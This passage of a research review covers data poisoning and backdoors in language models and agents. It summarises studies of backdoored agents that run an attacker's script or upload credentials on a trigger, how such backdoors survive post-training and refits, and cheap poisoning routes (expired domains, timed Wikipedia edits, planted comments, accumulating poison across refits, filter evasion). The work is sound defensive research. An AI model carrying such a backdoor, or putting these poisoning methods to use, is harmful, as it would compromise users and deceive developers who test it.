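Early results on post-training were mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish survived post-training, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, not through pretraining data. It remained unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action after full post-training.

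Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that old poison can survive a refit. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line commands. This post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

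The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once, averaged over three training runs.

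| Trigger and model size | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Range of final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
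| Rare string, 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Preference training and reinforcement learning changed these rates very little. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% in the 4B model, because the model had not yet learned the chat format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have underestimated the backdoor.

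The success rate per try was lower. The final 4B agent issued the attacker's command in 50.9% of tries with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of them would have had at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts. Hu and colleagues count 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

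Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries, and the clean agents never issued it.

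Some poison was much less durable. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in a different form, the 4B agent's final success rate was only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. When they cut the more durable poison to one two-hundredth of its original amount, the success rate with the rare string was 1.4%, though they tried this in only one run.

Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models retain rare associations better. They expect the problem to be at least as severe in much larger commercial models but could not afford to test this. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, however, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks made around fine-tuning and found that success did not rise steadily with model size, though they did not include pretraining poison.

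### Fine-tuning a model that someone else poisoned

Clean fine-tuning was much more effective against backdoors in a study of models from an untrusted supplier. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models by fine-tuning them to send a file of passwords to the attacker when the code contained a trigger. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 clean examples of coding work and training it further with reinforcement learning.

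They also tested versions of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened in advance to survive the clean training. The table shows how often the trigger worked in a single try. Before the clean training, the unstrengthened backdoor had worked every time.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
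|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor but never all of it, and reinforcement learning had little effect on what remained. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the increase could be chance. The strengthened backdoors are a bigger concern because they show that tests on a simple backdoor can overstate how well clean training would work against a careful attacker.

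The success rates of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors fell by at least 80 percentage points during fine-tuning, while that of the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted in the 4B model stayed at about 50% per try from fine-tuning onwards. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues spread their poison throughout pretraining, while Zhan and colleagues added theirs to a finished model. The studies also used different models, triggers and training data, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

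Planting the backdoor also damaged Zhan and colleagues' largest model (30B), which went from solving 33.7% of the problems in a standard coding test to solving 6.7%. Unlike with Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, a developer who knew the original score would have noticed the damage.

### Two rounds of clean training

A backdoor that survives one round of clean training may not survive the next. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) worked with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and planted a backdoor in the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models in two rounds, first on clean examples of the same task, and then on programming and mathematics problems together with a replay of clean examples from the original task.

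The success rate of a simple backdoor in the 1B model fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In the 1.5B model it fell from 46% to zero in the first round. But a backdoor designed to persist still worked 99–100% of the time after both rounds in all three models. Reversing the order of the rounds made almost no difference.

Replay helped to preserve the backdoor. With replay, the persistent backdoor in the 1.5B model worked every time after the second round, and the model's accuracy on the original task was 88%. Without replay, the backdoor worked 67% of the time and accuracy fell to 81%. Cui and colleagues found that even clean replay can preserve a backdoor, because it protects what the model learned together with the backdoor. The earlier concern was that an operator might replay an old poisoned page. Operators can't easily give up replay, because they use it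 to stop a model forgetting useful knowledge.

### Starting again with an uncleaned archive

If the archive still contains the poisoned examples, a model trained from scratch can learn the same backdoor again. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how many of the poisoned examples an operator has to find to prevent this. They put a small white patch on 500 of a classifier's 50,000 training images and gave those images the wrong label. They then deleted some of the poisoned images and trained a new classifier on the rest.

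Deleting fewer than 80% of the poisoned images did not help. If an operator had found and deleted 350 of the 500, 150 would have remained, or about 0.3% of the training data, and a complete retraining would not have weakened the backdoor.

By contrast, when Goel and colleagues mislabelled half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, the retrained classifier became more accurate as they found more of the wrong labels. This is probably because correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the wrong labels, so every deletion shifts the balance towards the correct ones. No clean image contained the white patch, so nothing in the remaining data counteracted the poisoned images.

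When someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the company knows which examples to remove, and retraining without them is the best possible solution. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* showed that retraining is not the best solution when the operator has found only some of the poison, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats this point.

A short training window eventually drops old poison even if nobody has found it. But this is much less practical for a language model than for a spam filter, because a language model also needs older text.

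### Removing poison without starting again

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training examples from a finished model without training a new one. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The models had been poisoned in several ways, including with backdoors and attacks that reduce overall accuracy. The methods were given every poisoned example, which is more than an operator could usually identify. None of them reversed all of the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods currently offer little advantage over retraining.

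*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that how well a method works depends heavily on the type and amount of poison. One method removed the effect of 2,500 wrong labels while keeping an image classifier accurate, but could not do both with 5,000.

Unlearning has had some success against backdoors, even when the operator has found only a few of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor from their image classifier when they had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas retraining from scratch had failed even when they had identified far more.

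The method probably worked because the backdoor depended heavily on a small number of weights. It failed completely on the mislabelled cats and dogs, whose effect seemed to be spread over many more weights. The method also made the classifier about nine percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also reports removing poison, by tracing a model's wrong outputs to the training examples responsible and unlearning those.

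A behaviour that has stopped appearing may still be stored in the weights. Łucki and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied language models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, and found that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples brought most of it back. If backdoors behave the same way, an ordinary refit could restore one by accident, or an attacker could revive one with much less poison than it took to plant. This is only an analogy, because the study tested knowledge, not backdoors.

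### How far post-training results apply to refits

Hu et al. and Zhan et al. studied post-training, which differs from a periodic refit. Post-training is short and teaches the model a new format and new skills. In Hu et al.'s 4B model, the three post-training stages together used about 6% as much processor time as pretraining. A periodic refit trains on newer data of much the same kind as before, may last longer and happens repeatedly.

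A developer who refits a pretrained language model also has to post-train the new version, and Hu and colleagues' results show that clean post-training can't be relied on to remove what is left of an old backdoor. Their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive several rounds of continued pretraining.

Souly and colleagues' work on Pythia is closer to a refit, because they continued pretraining on the same kind of text. But they did this only once, for 1,700 steps, which is about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining. The text they used was also cleaner than most operators could expect, since new web crawls mostly revisit old addresses, as Öncel and colleagues found.

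How long a backdoor survives depends on how its success rate declines over repeated refits. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time after one clean refit. If each further refit halves its success rate, it will work about 3% of the time after six refits. If the rate instead falls logarithmically, by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in total clean training, it will still work about 82% of the time after six refits of equal length. Researchers can't reliably tell which pattern applies from measurements of a single refit.

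### An experiment over several refits

Researchers could answer the question by poisoning the first batch of training data for a model and then refitting it six times on later, clean data. They would compare four ways of refitting:

| Type of refit | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Old | New text only |
| Continued training with replay | Old | New text and some of the original data, including poison |
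| From scratch on the full archive | Fresh | All text so far, including poison |
| From scratch on a recent window | Fresh | New text only |

They would apply the same clean post-training after each refit and measure attack success before and after that post-training. They would also need a model that had never been poisoned, for comparison, and several runs of each type. Hu and colleagues' three runs with the 1.7B model gave final attack success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a single run could be very misleading.

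Refitting from scratch on a recent window should remove the backdoor the first time. If it doesn't, some poison must have got into the supposedly clean text. Refitting from scratch on the full archive should keep bringing the backdoor back, unless the growing amount of clean text eventually weakens it. The result of continued training is the hardest to predict, and the researchers should include a backdoor designed to persist, since simple ones disappear more easily.

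The computing time would be considerable but not prohibitive. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' 4B model took four and a half days on 16 processors, so each run of six from-scratch refits at that size would take about 27 days on the same hardware.

After the last refit, the researchers could train both the continued-training model and the model that had never been poisoned on a few new poisoned examples. If the continued-training model needed far fewer examples for the trigger to work, the clean refits had suppressed the original backdoor without removing it.

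## Whether the share of poisoned data matters or the number of documents

An attacker who controls a share *v* of the new data can shift a running mean by at most *v*/(1 − *v*) radii on average, so an operator can weaken the attack by adding clean data. If language models worked the same way, the size of their training sets would protect them. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to publish 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length.

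Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

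Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

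The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

Earlier clean training gave no protection either. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining and trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned to switch from English to German after about four batches.

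Fine-tuning gave a similar result. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate of the language-switching backdoor above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For the harmful-request backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = 0.86^*b*

Here *n* is the size of the training set and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may not hold for much larger sets.

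### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean data they are trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant when they fine-tuned a single model on more data.

A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total for the attack to work. They also suspect, therefore, that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, however many clean batches come in between.

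Another likely reason is that clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. Ordinary points pull a running mean back towards its original position, but text without the trigger can't train the model to respond differently to the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why neural networks differ from simpler models. They calculated how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must move an input, for a backdoor to work at a given share of poisoned data. In a linear model, the required strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the share. In a simple model that learns its own features, it is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the share, because the model can develop a detector for the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong,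 while the feature-learning model needs one only about three times as strong.

Experiments with neural networks on small image datasets showed the same advantage for feature learning. But the share of poisoned data still matters in this theory, so the theory explains only part of what Souly and colleagues found. It is also unclear what the strength of a trigger would mean when the trigger is a fixed phrase in a text.

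### Attacks for which the share may still matter

Clean data should offer more protection when it contradicts the poison. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of true and false statements, for example about the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Every run was the same length, so more false statements also meant fewer true ones. The results fit the idea that true statements counteract false ones, but they can't show whether the number or the share of false statements caused the increase.

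The share also seems to matter for attacks that reduce a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poison share. They did not test backdoors.

A large body of false information may be hard to plant when it makes up a small share of the training data, even if it is repeated many times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded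 30%.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model learns the biographies only if doing so reduces its overall error more than learning other text would. Larger models can learn them when they make up a smaller share of the data. A rule that links one trigger to one response takes very little capacity, so this limit probably doesn't protect against simple backdoors. An attacker could also get around it by planting fewer facts and repeating each more often, which Gu and colleagues found helps models learn facts that make up a small share of the data.

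### Other backdoors and larger models

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters for an agent. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time.

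No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of success. The attack succeeded in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poison, but in only 6 of 17 with 35–45%. Chance also mattered, as four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

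Adding clean data did help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. With 795 clean examples, all 11 models that learned the backdoor also uploaded credentials too often without the trigger. With 3,181, all 23 models that learned it did so at most 2% of the time. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

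Attacks differ widely in how many poisoned examples they need. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. That attack targeted an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the main model.

| Attack | Training data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 6–260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
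| Switch to German, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 |
| Adapter backdoor (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | About 550 examples | 23 |
| Credential upload, fine-tuning (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 795–3,181 clean examples | About 1,000 |

The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on training settings. For the switch to German, it fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one attack, and operators shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

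Nobody has yet shown that so few documents can plant a complex behaviour in a very large model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about data theft by an agent. Souly and colleagues also did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training. When Hu and colleagues did so, their agent backdoor rarely worked, even with 2,500 poisoned documents. They never varied the amount of pretraining data, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the data.

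There is little sign that size alone protects a model. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned fine-tuning on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability.

### How poison could build up over several refits

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, an attacker could succeed by adding a few at a time. This is an inference, because none of these researchers repeatedly refitted a model as new poisoned documents came in.

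Suppose 40 poisoned documents enter the training data in each refit cycle, 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, and the operator trains each new model from scratch on the whole archive. The archive contains 240 poisoned documents after six cycles and 280 after seven, so the seventh model learns the backdoor. If clean data also arrives at a steady rate, an operator who monitors only the poisoned share of the data will see no change.

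The table compares this with other policies.

| Policy | Poisoned documents kept per cycle | Largest total in the training set | First cycle with at least 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole archive | 40 | Keeps growing | 7th |
| Keep the last three cycles | 40 | 120 | Never |
| Keep the archive, filter out 90% of poison | 4 | Keeps growing | 63rd |
| The same filter, but ten times as many submissions | 40 | Keeps growing | 7th |

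With monthly refits, the filter delays the backdoor by more than four and a half years, unless the attacker submits 400 documents per cycle instead of 40. If the filter were combined with a three-cycle window, an attacker submitting 40 documents per cycle would have only 12 poisoned documents in the window, and would have to submit 834 per cycle to reach 250.

The window alone leaves a smaller safety margin than the table suggests. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, but they tested no number in between, so 120 might be enough. A two-cycle window would hold 80, which is below the 100 that were too few.

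A short window makes a running-mean detector easier to attack, because it drops the old ordinary points that would have slowed the shift. The detector also carries the shift forward, since it uses its current mean to choose which new points to accept. A language model trained from scratch carries nothing forward from the previous model. If old clean text does little to stop a backdoor, dropping old data sacrifices little protection and keeps down the number of poisoned documents.

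This works only if old poison leaves the training set, but a poisoned page that stays online can return in every crawl. The operator would have to base the window on the date a text first appeared in a crawl rather than on the date of its latest copy.

It also works only for refits from scratch. With continued training, the old weights may keep some of the effect of documents that the operator has deleted. As a rough model, suppose each cycle preserves a fraction *r* of the effect of earlier poison, and the effects add up. The total then approaches the equivalent of

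40/(1 − *r*) documents

If half of the effect survives each cycle, the limit is 80 documents. If 90% survives, the limit is 400, and the total passes 250 in the tenth cycle. Nobody has measured *r*, the fraction that survives, over repeated refits, and partial backdoors may not add up this way.

### Testing number against share for harder attacks

To find out whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for a harder attack, researchers would have to vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately. They could do this with Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, keeping the model size and post-training the same. The table shows the poison share for nine possible combinations, assuming 200 tokens per poisoned document, as in Hu and colleagues' data.

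| Poisoned documents | 25 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.006% |
| 500,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 2,000,000 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

If only the number of poisoned documents matters, the success rate should be about the same across each row. If only their share matters, the three combinations with 0.1% poison should give similar results. If both matter, the success rate should fall along each row, but more slowly than if only the share mattered. The researchers would need to run each combination several times and then repeat the test with larger models.

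A separate experiment could test whether the effects of poison accumulate in a model's weights from one training cycle to the next. Researchers could give one model 280 poisoned documents in a single cycle and a second model 40 in each of seven cycles of continued training, with the same total amount of clean text. If the second model's backdoor turned out much weaker, the clean text between cycles of poisoning would have partly reversed the attack.

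## Whether curation can keep attackers out of the new training data

In the examples above, a fixed number of poisoned documents reached the training data in each refit cycle. In practice, the number depends on curation, which means choosing, filtering, labelling or rewriting data before a model trains on it. An attacker has to put text where developers collect it, and the text then has to get through curation.

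### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to poison datasets that many developers share. One works on image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. When the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

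This is a particular risk for refits because a developer who downloads an old dataset again gets whatever is at those addresses now, which may differ from what the previous model trained on. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already carried out this attack.

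The other method targets the Wikipedia snapshots that developers use as training data. Wikipedia copied its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would copy an article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make a malicious edit just before. Even if an editor soon reversed the change, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents. They expected a real attack to poison fewer, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. Their estimates were higher for many smaller editions, with a median of 8.2% across languages and a maximum of 25.3%.

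Some of these gaps have since closed. The maintainers of six image datasets now publish hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does, and the most popular download program can check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

Wikipedia is also a very small part of a modern training set. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

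### Comments on other people's websites

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would end up in a dataset like Dolma 3. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the filters that Dolma 3's developers had published, without posting anything on real websites.

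They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When software extracted the main text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts, which are easy to automate.

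The true number is probably higher, because many websites delete spam and Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The figure of 250 may not apply either, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words and were much shorter than Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents.

Some ways of getting text into the training data, such as buying advertisements, don't work at all. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no advertisers' text. Scripts load most advertisements after a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts.

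To test whether planted comments would affect a model, the researchers pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that one company was better than a competitor. When these claims made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, these figures fell to 53.6% and 51.3%. Post-training therefore removed most of this bias, although it had left Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor largely intact.

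### The Pravda network

Propagandists already publish text on the scale of a training set. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reported that the monitoring group CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million of the network's articles in 47 languages. The network was adding about 18,000 a day in October 2026, more than a year after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company behind it.

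Some of this material has reached the archives that developers use. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That number is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each Common Crawl release. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. But Pravda's articles make claims that other pages contradict, and for such claims the articles' share of the data may matter more than the number of articles.

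It is unclear whether any model has learned from these articles. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its training data predated most of the articles. Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a website from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the wording.

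Most of the widely quoted figures concern chatbots that search the web. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports the monitoring company NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated Pravda narratives in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a later test in which only 5% of 416 answers supported false claims and 8% cited Pravda websites. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that reliable sources hardly covered. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation.

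How often models repeat false claims depends heavily on the questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked about contested topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned websites in about 70% of their answers.

A chatbot can repeat an article it has just found online even if its model never trained on it. These results are therefore weak evidence about poisoned training data, and an operator can deal with the problem by blocking the websites from the chatbot's searches, without refitting the model.

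The evidence of intent is better. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned networks of websites, some resembling Wikipedia, to influence search engines and chatbots. One plan, aimed at Germany, called for about 200,000 pages.

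State propaganda can reach a training set openly. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web pages, for articles from state-funded media. Among the English articles, the share from government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. State media of both kinds supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. A developer who refits on newer crawls may therefore get more one-sided news coverage, even if propagandists do nothing new.

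### Fixed copies and known sources

An operator can keep a copy or a hash of every document and check before each refit that nothing has changed. This stops the expired-domain attack if the original was clean, but files on legitimate websites also change. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. A strict check would have rejected more than 60% of the available images, even though Carlini and colleagues had found no sign of an attack on the dataset.

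The US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners recommend similar measures in *AI Data Security* (2025). They advise operators to record where their data came from, use digital signatures to detect tampering and verify data before training on it. These steps help more with old data reused in a refit than with new web pages, which have no trusted earlier version. A signature can show who supplied a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it was already poisoned.

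Operators can also exclude sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on official and other blocklists, but still found Russian propaganda in what was left. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

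The blocklists only work for websites that someone has already identified, and a propagandist can register new ones. The topic filter can catch articles from unknown websites, but it deletes accurate articles about a war along with false ones. It also covered only Russian text, while the Pravda network publishes in 47 languages.

To counter planted comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Removing comments would block this kind of attack almost completely, but the model would also lose useful discussions.

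### Waiting before using new text

Delay gives other people time to find and remove an attack. Of the malicious edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually reverse, they reverse about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied corrections from trusted editors, it would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as it would with a five-minute delay. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because attackers could no longer time their edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit.

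A day's delay matters very little when a developer refits a language model every few months, but more when an operator refits a spam filter daily.

But waiting helps only if someone is checking the text. The owners of a Pravda website have no reason to correct it, so its articles would be just as misleading after a year. Readers also can't report a backdoor that looks like a harmless technical note. Delay is therefore a poor defence against text that attackers publish themselves, though it works well against vandalism on a well-moderated website.

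### Filters for quality and unusual text

Quality filters remove a lot of text, but they don't specifically remove poison. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the Dolma 3 filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short malicious comment can get through if the article above it is good.

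An attacker who knows how an anomaly filter works can avoid standing out. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) demonstrated this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each looked normal beside the others, and kept them within the range the filters accepted. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron email rose from 3% to 24% despite the defences. The same defences stopped attacks that were not designed to evade them.

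Knowing the filters seems to help attackers less when they control only a small part of each page. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite planted comments, using the published filters' results as feedback, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the rest of the page largely determines the score. An attacker who owns a website, however, can rewrite the whole page.

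Poison can also be ordinary prose, which is harder to filter than text with a recognisable format. The most durable poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments consisted of documents such as notes on software changes, which mentioned the attacker's command as a routine step. Poison that imitated conversations with an AI agent was less effective, and curators could have recognised it by its format.

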